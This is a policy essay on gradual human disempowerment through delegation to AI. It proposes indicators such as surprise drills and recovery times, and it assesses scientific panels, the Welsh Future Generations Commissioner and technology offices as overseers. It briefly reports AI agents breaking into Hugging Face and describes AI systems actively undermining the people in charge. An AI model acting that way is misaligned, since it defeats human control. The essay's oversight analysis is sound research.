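There is no known level of delegation beyond which people could not recover their influence, and a single level might not make sense for all decisions. AI could safely settle 95% of refund requests, while letting it settle 5% of disputes over who may vote would be alarming. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people can delegate without being disempowered as long as they can undo it, so a sensible threshold would concern reversibility. For example, an auditor could investigate any benefits office that would need more than a month to resume decisions without its AI. Officials should present such a limit as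 a judgement about acceptable risk, not as a scientific finding.

Once officials have a target, they may improve the figure without improving what it is meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. An office that knew the date of its drill could bring back retired caseworkers for the week. A ministry could test only the systems that were easiest to change. In a list of research projects, Douglas asks how to act on indicators without this happening, and points out that governments may themselves have an incentive to reduce human influence. Surprise drills, with outsiders choosing the offices and the rules, would make cheating harder.

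A subtler way to improve the figures is to change what people want. If AI persuaded citizens to support whatever the government was about to do, policy would appear to follow public opinion perfectly. Gilens and Page acknowledge that their results provide little evidence about this power to shape opinion. Analysts could look for sudden shifts in opinion that favour an AI system's owner, but they would struggle to distinguish manipulation from persuasion by good arguments.

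Douglas also asks how to build a representative set of indicators and account for important things that are hard to measure. Some of the most valuable human influence is rarely visible. A police officer who would refuse an unlawful order may never receive one, and no register lists the proposals that an adviser, human or artificial, left out of a minister's briefing. Listing these gaps beside the scores would at least remind readers that a stable index covers only part of the problem. Historians and journalists could study individual cases.

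### The smallest useful set

Four measures would be enough to start testing the thesis.

| Measure | How to collect it | What would count against the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Share of selected decisions, such as loans and benefits, that AI settles alone | It stops rising even where AI could do the rest more cheaply |
| Response | Share of decisions that change as they should in a surprise drill | It stays high where delegation has risen most |
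| Recovery | Days an organisation needs to work without its AI or replace it | It stays short where delegation has risen most |
| Public control | How closely policy follows public support, over several years | It is no weaker where governments depend less on people's work |

Drills show whether the people in charge of an institution can still direct it, and councils, banks and newspapers could all run them. Drills don't show whether the public can influence the people in charge, so the set of indicators also needs a measure of public control. The labour share could help explain a decline in that control, but it can't establish that a decline has happened.

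A fall in any of these measures would not prove the thesis, since lobbying or a badly written contract could also cause it. The evidence would be stronger if response and recovery got worse soon after offices adopted AI, while similar offices that had not yet adopted it stayed the same.

Suppose AI's share of benefit decisions rose from 20% to 80% over ten years, while offices still made 90% of the required changes in drills and policy followed public opinion as closely as before. That would be substantial evidence against the claim that delegation gradually erodes influence. Supporters of the claim could reply that the loss comes later, when institutions hardly need people. To keep the claim testable, they would have to say in advance how much delegation they expect there to be before influence declines.

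## Could a scientific panel be the owner?

Supporters and critics of the thesis could agree on such predictions, but somebody would then have to check them against the evidence and tell governments the result. Scientific assessment panels do this for climate change and the ozone layer, and two international groups now do something similar for AI. A panel can only advise, so its influence depends largely on who has to respond to its findings.

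### How the climate panel reaches a finding

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It assesses published research and does no new research of its own. The figures below are for its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change.

1. In the scoping stage, experts draft an outline of the report. The member governments then meet to approve it, which settles the questions the authors will answer.
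2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among them. The 2021 report had 234 authors from 66 countries.
3. The authors assess the published work, which in this case meant more than 14,000 sources. Outside experts review a first draft, and experts and governments review a second. The authors had to answer 78,007 comments.
4. Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and all of them must accept each sentence. Authors attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters behind it. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without editing them.

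The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates the evidence for its findings as limited, medium or robust and the agreement between studies as low, medium or high. This system would suit the dispute over gradual disempowerment, because a panel could publish a claim marked "limited evidence, low agreement" instead of leaving it out.

A full cycle of IPCC reports takes six to seven years, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The delay has a benefit, because a government that has accepted every sentence of a summary can't easily dismiss it later.

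### What the climate and ozone panels changed

The ozone panels' findings can become law more directly. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires member countries to reassess its controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels beforehand. Governments don't edit the panels' reports line by line. They consider the findings at their meetings, where they can speed up the phase-out of any chemical the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority with enough support from both rich and developing countries can decide. The new limit binds every member, normally after six months, without further ratification.

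In 1987 countries agreed only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). After the panels' first reports, they agreed in 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. By 2022 the world had phased out nearly 99% of the banned chemicals, and the scientific panel expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

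The IPCC's influence is harder to trace. Its first report, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention of 1992. After its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the British government asked its Climate Change Committee to reconsider the national target. The committee recommended net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made that law in 2019. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are roughly 60% higher than in 1990.

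The treaty explains only part of this difference. A few companies made CFCs and found substitutes at a tolerable cost, whereas most of the world economy ran on fossil fuels. Gradual disempowerment is more like climate change, because millions of organisations would gain from delegating work to AI and have no obvious substitute for it.

### The UN's panel on AI

Governments designed the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI differently from the IPCC, though United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) observes that people often compare the two. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, in the same resolution that set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments, companies and civil society discuss AI.

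According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must present the Dialogue with an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It may also write briefs on subjects it chooses and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its reports must be relevant to policy but can't recommend policies, and the panel can't set or enforce rules.

More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 seats. The Secretary-General proposed a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members to three-year terms in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality. Oweke points out that four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

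The panel's findings do not go to governments for approval. Developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for political influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had suggested a compromise, with a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of experts. Under the design governments chose, the panel could start studying gradual disempowerment now without anyone's permission, but no government would have endorsed the result.

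The resolution also limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, so the panel can study what happens when AI replaces police officers but not when it replaces soldiers.

### What the panel has found so far

The panel took three months to write its first report, which was for the Dialogue's meeting in July 2026. None of the report's seven subject areas is devoted to a society's loss of influence over its institutions, but several passages deal with parts of the problem.

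The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports a relative fall in employment of about 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. It also cites a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold and real wages fall sharply. In that scenario, labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. Other forecasts it cites are far milder, and the panel calls the distribution of gains the unresolved core question. It asks what would happen to tax systems that depend on wages, but does not ask whether governments would then listen less to the people who used to pay those taxes.

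One chapter has "autonomy" in its title, but deals mostly with neglected languages, child safety, and chatbots that people use for company or therapy. Elsewhere the panel warns that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. Those countries would lose influence to other countries, but people in the countries that gain influence could be losing it too.

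In its most useful passages, which are on delegation, the panel writes that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about intervention, reversibility and accountability. It adds that putting a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, doesn't automatically improve the outcome. One way to measure reversibility would be to time how long an organisation takes to recover without its AI.

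The panel also admits that it can't yet assess the thesis. Researchers don't understand well how individual interactions with AI add up to effects on civic participation or social cohesion, and existing studies capture "snapshots" but "not the cumulative trajectory". The most direct statement about influence at the launch came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who is not on the panel. He warned that the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have (UN News, 2026).

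The first thematic brief, in September, was about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), which announced the brief, defined loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, covers control over AI systems but not over institutions. The choice of subject fits the claim that crises draw attention away from slow problems, but a later brief covered a slow problem, building the capacities that countries need to benefit from AI (UN Innovation Network, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*).

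### The International AI Safety Report

A second assessment grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also leads this assessment. Its first edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024), drew on 75 experts, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The independent experts had full discretion over the content, but the report covered only general-purpose AI, and mainly its risks.

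The 2026 edition, published in February, concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems. It has two chapters on systemic risks, one about labour markets and the other about human autonomy. In the first, the experts find no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. They say economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those AI takes over.

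The chapter on autonomy is about how AI affects individuals. The experts cite early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept its output without enough scrutiny. Like Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude, the chapter doesn't cover how AI affects institutions.

The January 2025 edition came closer to the thesis in one passage, where the experts distinguished active from passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems undermine the people in charge. In passive loss, people stop exercising oversight because they trust the systems or can't understand them. The experts dealt mainly with the active kind. At a session on the 2026 edition, Bengio described autonomous agents as an important new risk that reduces human oversight (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026)), so a future edition could return to the passive kind.

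### Assessing something without a unit

The climate and ozone panels began with quantities that everyone accepted. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and ozone over Antarctica for about as long. British researchers could recognise the ozone hole because they had decades of earlier readings. The influence people hold has no agreed unit and no long series of measurements.

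A panel can start work without proof that a problem exists. In 1990 the IPCC thought a clear sign of human-caused warming was unlikely for at least another decade, but its scientists knew what to look for and had the instruments to find it.

Biodiversity is a better comparison, since no single number can measure it either. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, a newer body similar to the IPCC, uses many indicators. In 2019 it estimated that around a million species were at risk of extinction, and governments drew on its work when they agreed new conservation targets in 2022. An AI panel could also report several measures without merging them. But biologists can already count species, whereas nobody has begun the drills that would show whether officials can still change an AI's decisions.

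The UN panel can't start them itself, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research. But a panel's reports can create demand for new studies. When governments asked the IPCC in 2015 for a report on 1.5°C of warming, few studies of that level existed, and researchers produced many more before the deadline. A panel can also write methods for others to use. An IPCC task force sets out how countries should calculate their emissions, and governments do the calculating. An AI panel could similarly specify how to run a drill or count decisions that no person reviewed, so that results from Kenya and Canada would be comparable.

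Neither method would require anyone to supply the figures. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that AI's economic and social effects will remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistics and developers give statisticians more access. The ozone panels have less of this difficulty because the Montreal Protocol requires each country to report every year how much of each chemical it produces, imports and exports.

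### Is a yearly report fast enough?

The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks become 3.3 to 8 times longer between one annual report and the next. If the slower rate lasted for a six-year IPCC cycle, they would become more than a thousand times longer.

For gradual disempowerment, though, these figures exaggerate the problem. Organisations take time to reorganise around a new model, so measuring once a year how many decisions they had delegated to AI would be enough to reveal a trend. The slowest step is the research a panel has to wait for. Gilens and Page's study of American policy, for example, appeared 12 years after the last of the proposals it covered. A panel that reviewed only such studies would be describing the previous decade even if it reported every month.

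Briefs are quicker to produce than annual reports. The panel published an advance unedited version of its first brief about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. But briefs get less scientific scrutiny, as Oweke notes. As a compromise, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that working groups report every six months and release extra reports on urgent subjects.

AI could also help a panel read faster. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) argues that the IPCC will have to choose how far to use AI to find studies, assess them and communicate the results, and that these decisions are political as well as technical. A panel on human influence would have a particular reason to state which judgements its members made themselves.

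### When governments approve findings about themselves

Line-by-line approval by governments is a greater danger for this subject than for climate science. In 2014 governments cut almost three-quarters of the text on international cooperation from an IPCC summary, according to Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the underlying chapter. Delegates removed whatever made any one government uncomfortable. The cuts did not affect the full chapter, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

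Many findings about gradual disempowerment would concern what governments do. Suppose a draft summary stated that benefits offices in 14 of 20 countries could not operate for a month without AI. If each of 195 governments had an independent 1% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 86%. An objection might change the sentence to "some public bodies face challenges of continuity". A government that relied less on its citizens might also have more reason to object.

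The UN panel avoids such negotiations, and its first report contains material that several governments would probably have tried to remove. For example, it cites a study of 37 countries which found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably. But the panel is also cautious. When it describes AI-generated recordings in elections, it mentions cloned voices of "a sitting Head of State" and an opposition figure without naming them or their countries.

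Expert consensus can also obscure who is responsible. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop it. He traces this to earlier official definitions and an apparent wish to be neutral. The same wording could also hide the managers and ministers who decide to delegate to AI, whom an owner of this risk would most need to question.

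### How panels do on the four tests

| | Ozone panels | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | A treaty requires regular assessments | Broad enough for gradual disempowerment, with no duty to cover it | Risks of general-purpose AI, with no duty to cover it |
| Information | Research, plus yearly data that countries must report | Existing research | Existing research |
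| Power | Countries must reassess their controls | Findings go to a forum that can't make rules | No one has to respond |
| Accountability | To the treaty's members | Three-year terms, but nobody answers for missing this trend | Nobody answers for missing this trend |

The UN panel is hard to hold accountable because it is independent. If governments could dismiss members for overlooking a problem, they could also dismiss them for finding one. It would be fairer to require the panel to follow a set process, such as reporting on the same measures every year and explaining why it dropped any.

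A panel's main advantages are legitimacy and low cost. A government that distrusts American companies or European regulators might still accept figures from a group with members from every region. The IPCC's central budget is usually below 10 million Swiss francs a year, largely because its authors are unpaid. The UN panel thanks only three governments (Germany, Japan and Spain) and one private fund for contributions to its first report, so it would need steadier funding to follow a trend for decades.

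Governments could give the panel a firmer remit without creating a new body. The panel has offered to take on tasks that member states set, and it is preparing its next annual report for the Dialogue's meeting in May 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*). Governments could ask for a chapter in every annual report on how much public bodies and large companies delegate to AI, and how quickly people could take the work back. The power to make somebody respond would have to come from elsewhere, such as national laws requiring each government to answer the chapter in its parliament.

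## Could future-generations commissioners or parliamentary technology offices be the owner?

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* created a Future Generations Commissioner to represent people not yet born, and it requires public bodies to respond to the commissioner. Several other parliaments have offices that study new technologies for their members. Both kinds of institution are meant to attend to slow problems that governments facing regular elections might neglect, so they can examine gradual disempowerment without waiting for an accident.

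### What the Welsh commissioner can do

The Commissioner must guard the interests of future generations and monitor whether public bodies meet the "well-being objectives" that the law requires them to set. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, counts 55 of these bodies, including the Welsh ministers, councils and health boards. Ministers appoint the Commissioner for seven years. Derek Walker, the second Commissioner, serves until 2030.

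The Commissioner's strongest power is to review how well a public body takes account of the long-term effects of its actions. During a review, the Commissioner can demand relevant information from the body unless another law forbids its release. Under the Act, the body must then take all reasonable steps to follow the Commissioner's recommendations, unless it has a good reason not to or decides to deal with the matter in another way.

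The first Commissioner, Sophie Howe, carried out two of these reviews, one on public procurement and one on how the Welsh Government applied the Act. By February 2026 Walker had not announced one. Money is part of the problem. The office received roughly £1.5 million a year for most of its first decade. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, found that an accounting rule prevented the office from carrying over reserves to pay for reviews. The committee called this unacceptable.

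Public bodies do respond to the Commissioner's advice. *Cymru Can* (2026), by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, reports that 50 public bodies answered the 50 recommendations in Walker's 2025 report, and that they had adopted 22% of these and accepted another 30%. These are the office's own figures, and a body that accepts a recommendation may not carry it out.

### Did the Commissioner stop a motorway?

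The best-known case is a plan for a 14-mile motorway south of Newport to relieve congestion on the M4. It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) put the cost at £1.57 billion in 2019 prices, and the government had already spent £114 million developing the plan. After a public inquiry that sat for 83 days, the inspector recommended building the road, but First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected the plan in June 2019.

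Howe had argued that the road conflicted with the Act. The government told the inquiry that her suggestions were "wholly unwarranted", as Clark (2018) reported in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*. She then published a report on alternatives. The journalist Liz Fisher, in *Societal change in Wales*, called her intervention a major factor in the decision. UK Human Rights Blog's *M4 Newport relief road scrapped* (2019) instead credits campaigners and their expert witnesses, but barristers from the chambers that runs the blog had represented the campaigners.

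Drakeford gave two reasons for refusing the road in his decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* (2019), and wrote that either would have been enough. The Cabinet had decided it could not afford the road, and he gave more weight than the inspector had to the damage it would do to the Gwent Levels. He mentioned the Act only to conclude that refusing the road would not breach it, and he did not mention Howe.

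The letter doesn't prove that she had no influence, because ministers write such letters with a possible court challenge in mind. Her public criticism may have made it easier for Drakeford to give the wetland priority. But environmental groups had made similar arguments, and the Cabinet's refusal to fund the road would have stopped it anyway. The case is therefore only weak evidence that a commissioner can change a major decision.

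The evidence is better that the Act and the Commissioner have influenced the rules that govern later decisions. Parkin, a professor of transport engineering, says the conditions that new Welsh road projects must now meet stem from the Act. In a written answer published by the Senedd, *WQ98173* (2026), the Welsh Government described the Commissioner as a leading factor in creating a legal duty on socially responsible procurement. A commissioner could affect delegation to AI in the same way, for example by persuading the government to require a recovery plan for every AI system it buys.

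So far the office has done little of this kind. Its strategy for 2023–2030 includes AI, and KHub's *Cymru Can* (2024) summarises its main concerns as skills, infrastructure, human rights and fairness. Walker's summary of his work in 2025–26, *A year of impact powering change*, covers food, rivers, culture and wages but does not mention AI.

### Finland and the European Union

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a deep recession after the collapse of the Soviet Union. *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, describes how the committee works. In each electoral term, the government writes a report on the country's long-term future. The committee, made up of members of parliament, takes evidence from researchers and the public, examines the report and holds the government to account for it.

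The committee also studies technology. In *Societal transformations 2026*, Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) used AI to help identify 100 technologies that could change Finnish society by 2045, and considered their wider effects. This kind of work can warn members of parliament about coming changes, but it doesn't measure what Finnish institutions have already handed over to AI.

The European Union has had a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, since December 2024, though he is also responsible for youth, culture and sport. The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*, published in March 2026, discusses AI mainly in terms of skills, access and ethics. In it, the Commission asks an existing ethics group for recommendations on "Fair Digital Futures". A citizens' panel that advised on the strategy wanted clear boundaries for the use of AI.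 The strategy only encourages member states to think further ahead, and The Good Lobby's *Europe's first intergenerational fairness strategy falls short on action* (2026) criticised it for lacking concrete measures.

One phrase in the strategy comes close to the idea of lasting human influence. Today's choices, according to the strategy, decide whether future generations inherit "growing constraints or greater capacity to act". The Commission also plans an Intergenerational Fairness Index, mainly to track inequalities in opportunity. The index could include a measure of how easily people can take back decisions from AI.

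### How technology assessment worked in Washington

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members felt that they depended too much on the president's agencies for technical advice. A typical study went through four stages:

1. The chair of a congressional committee asked for a study.
2. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, decided whether to approve it.
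3. OTA staff did the research with help from a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject. Other outsiders reviewed the draft.
4. The office published the results with a set of policy options, and left Congress to choose among them.

The OTA published about 750 reports. Some covered changes across a whole society, as a study of gradual disempowerment would have to. *Automation of America's Offices* (1985), for example, examined how computers were changing the amount and quality of office work.

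In 1995 Congress stopped funding the OTA. Republicans had just won control of both houses and promised to cut Congress's own spending, and the office cost about $22 million a year. Critics said its reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some Republicans also resented its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence programme. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

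No single body took over, and members of Congress relied on the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies and outside groups. GAO, Congress's auditor, began a small programme of technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in 2019. That team published a study of the environmental and human effects of generative AI in April 2025.

### The European offices

Several European parliaments set up similar offices, partly inspired by the OTA. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes briefings, usually about four pages long, which experts review before publication. In January 2025 it published two on AI in mental healthcare.

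A research institute in Karlsruhe has run the German parliament's technology assessment office since 1990. The office writes longer studies at the request of parliamentary committees. A 2022 study covered how algorithms in digital media affect public opinion, and a 2023 study covered ChatGPT and similar systems.

In the European Parliament, a panel of members chooses subjects and commissions researchers to study them. A 2019 study for the panel covered how public bodies could assess the effects of their algorithms before using them. The 2024 joint report of the European network of parliamentary technology offices was about AI and democracy.

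Parliamentary technology offices are used to explaining disputed evidence to politicians from rival parties, which would help with a thesis as uncertain as gradual disempowerment. But they normally study a subject only once, and a single report on AI and democracy can't show whether officials find it harder to overrule their AI systems than they did five years earlier.

### Collingridge's dilemma

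Technology assessment faces a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can easily change how the technology develops but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the 1900s that studied the motor car and worried most about dust from untarred roads. A century later, the Welsh inquiry considered a region that had organised much of its economy around driving.

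Gradual disempowerment would be a severe case because its effects could stay hard to see until late and could weaken the people who would have to correct them. Voters, unions and officials can still respond when a chemical turns out to be harmful, but they may no longer have much influence by the time a society discovers it has delegated too much to AI.

The harm from waiting can stay small for years and then rise sharply. Suppose a benefits office has 100 experienced caseworkers when it adopts AI, then loses 10% of those remaining each year without replacing them. It would have 35 left after 10 years and 12 after 20. If each could train two newcomers a year, who could then train others, the 35 could restore the office to full strength in one year and the 12 in two. Once the last one had left, nobody in the office could train a replacement.

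On these invented figures, waiting does little harm for a long time and then suddenly does a great deal. That supports Tom Davidson's view that people have time to respond to a gradual process, as long as somebody knows how many caseworkers are left.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct later, keep alternatives available and look for mistakes early, rather than rely on better forecasts to solve the dilemma. An institution could follow this advice without predicting whether AI will disempower people. It could track how long organisations would take to switch to working without their AI, and issue a warning when that time grew.

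### How they do on the four tests

| | Welsh Commissioner | Finland's committee | Technology offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Covers the needs of future generations, with no duty to study AI | Any long-term issue | Subjects that members of parliament choose |
| Information | Can demand it from public bodies during a review | Government's report each term, plus expert evidence | Mostly published research and expert advice |
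| Power | Public bodies need a reason to reject a recommendation after a review | Can question the government about its report | Advice only |
| Accountability | Ministers control appointment and funding | Members answer to voters | Answer to parliament for the quality of their studies |

The Welsh Commissioner comes closest to passing all four, but only for public bodies. None of these institutions could require a bank or newspaper to reveal how much it delegates to AI. In the regional example, the Commissioner could review the council's benefits system but not the bank's loans.

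The Commissioner is also in an awkward position, because the government that appoints and funds the office is one of the bodies it monitors. The Senedd committee suggested that parliament appoint and fund the Commissioner instead. It also proposed letting the Commissioner start legal challenges, partly because critics complained that the Act lacked effective enforcement powers.

### Do powerful bodies get abolished?

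Two other countries gave similar officials stronger powers and later took them away. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner could demand information from public bodies and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which could delay a vote. When his five-year term ended, the Knesset did not appoint a successor, and it abolished the post in 2010. Some members had complained about the commission's cost and how much it could interfere with their work.

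Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner for future generations in 2008. He investigated complaints, took part in court cases and could call on companies to stop unlawful environmental damage. In 2012, under a new constitutional system, Hungary merged its separate ombudsmen into one office. The commissioner for future generations became a deputy, who must rely on the main ombudsman to use most of the office's powers. The deputy still works mainly on environmental matters.

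These cases are limited evidence that politicians tolerate long-term bodies only while they are weak. The OTA could not delay a bill or order anyone to do anything, yet Congress closed it. Denmark's parliamentary technology board was also only advisory, and it lost its public funding after 2011 and continued as a private foundation. The Welsh Commissioner has more power than either did and has lasted ten years.

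| Institution | Power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | Could delay bills | Abolished |
| Hungary's commissioner | Could intervene in court cases | Reduced to a deputy |
| Welsh Commissioner | Public bodies must follow advice or have a reason not to | Survives |
| US technology office | Advice | Lost its funding |
| Danish technology board | Advice | Lost its public funding |
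| Finland's committee | Advice and questioning | Survives |
| British, German and EU technology offices | Advice | Survive |

There are too few cases to separate the effect of a body's power from the effect of its country's politics. Four bodies were closed or cut back, all soon after an election had produced a new parliament, but the survivors have been through changes of government too. Power probably makes a body more vulnerable by giving politicians a reason to want it gone, but a body with few defenders can be closed simply to save money.

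Finland's committee may have lasted partly because members of parliament run it themselves and would lose something if it closed. A body's work can also continue in another form, as in Scotland, where the parliament decided to dissolve its Futures Forum as a separate company and set up its own futures service instead.

### Words for a wider remit

Wales may soon have a chance to extend its Commissioner's remit. The government that took office after the May 2026 election has promised to review the Act. The Senedd committee wants draft findings by June 2027 and any changes in force before the 2030 election.

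The new wording would need to be precise. Mick Antoniw, a former legal adviser to the Welsh Government who helped scrutinise the original bill, has complained that the bill replaced the undefined idea of sustainability with "future generations", which might be just as vague (Caerphilly Observer). In 2019 Howe had to arrange a meeting with the government to discuss their fundamental differences over what the Act meant, according to Clark's *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (2019).

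The Act already concerns the ability of future generations to meet their own needs. An amendment could explain what this means for automated decisions:

> The ability of future generations to meet their own needs includes their ability to understand, change and reverse decisions that public bodies make using automated systems. Every year, each public body must publish how many of these decisions it made without a person examining the case, and how long it would need to make them without the system.

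The first sentence would give the Commissioner a clear remit, and the second would provide information without a much larger office. If the Commissioner could also take councils to court, a judge could decide whether a council had published its figures without having to decide whether people had lost influence.

This would still leave out private companies, and the Senedd has little power over employment law. A technology office that serves a national parliament could study the whole economy using data from the statistics office. Its founding rules could include a standing task:

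> Every two years, the Office must report on how far public bodies and large companies depend on AI, and how quickly people could take over the work. The responsible minister must reply in parliament within three months.

With a standing task, the study would not depend on a committee's interest, and the minister's duty to reply would give these offices some of the power they lack. Finland would need an even smaller change, because its government already reports to parliament on the future every term and could add a chapter on delegation.

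The two kinds of institution could also work together. Walker has proposed a Committee for the Future in the Senedd, with the Commissioner as its main adviser, much as the Auditor General advises the committee that examines public spending. The Commissioner would collect the figures from public bodies, and elected members would question ministers about them. Politicians who wanted to abolish the Commissioner would then face opposition from a committee of their colleagues.
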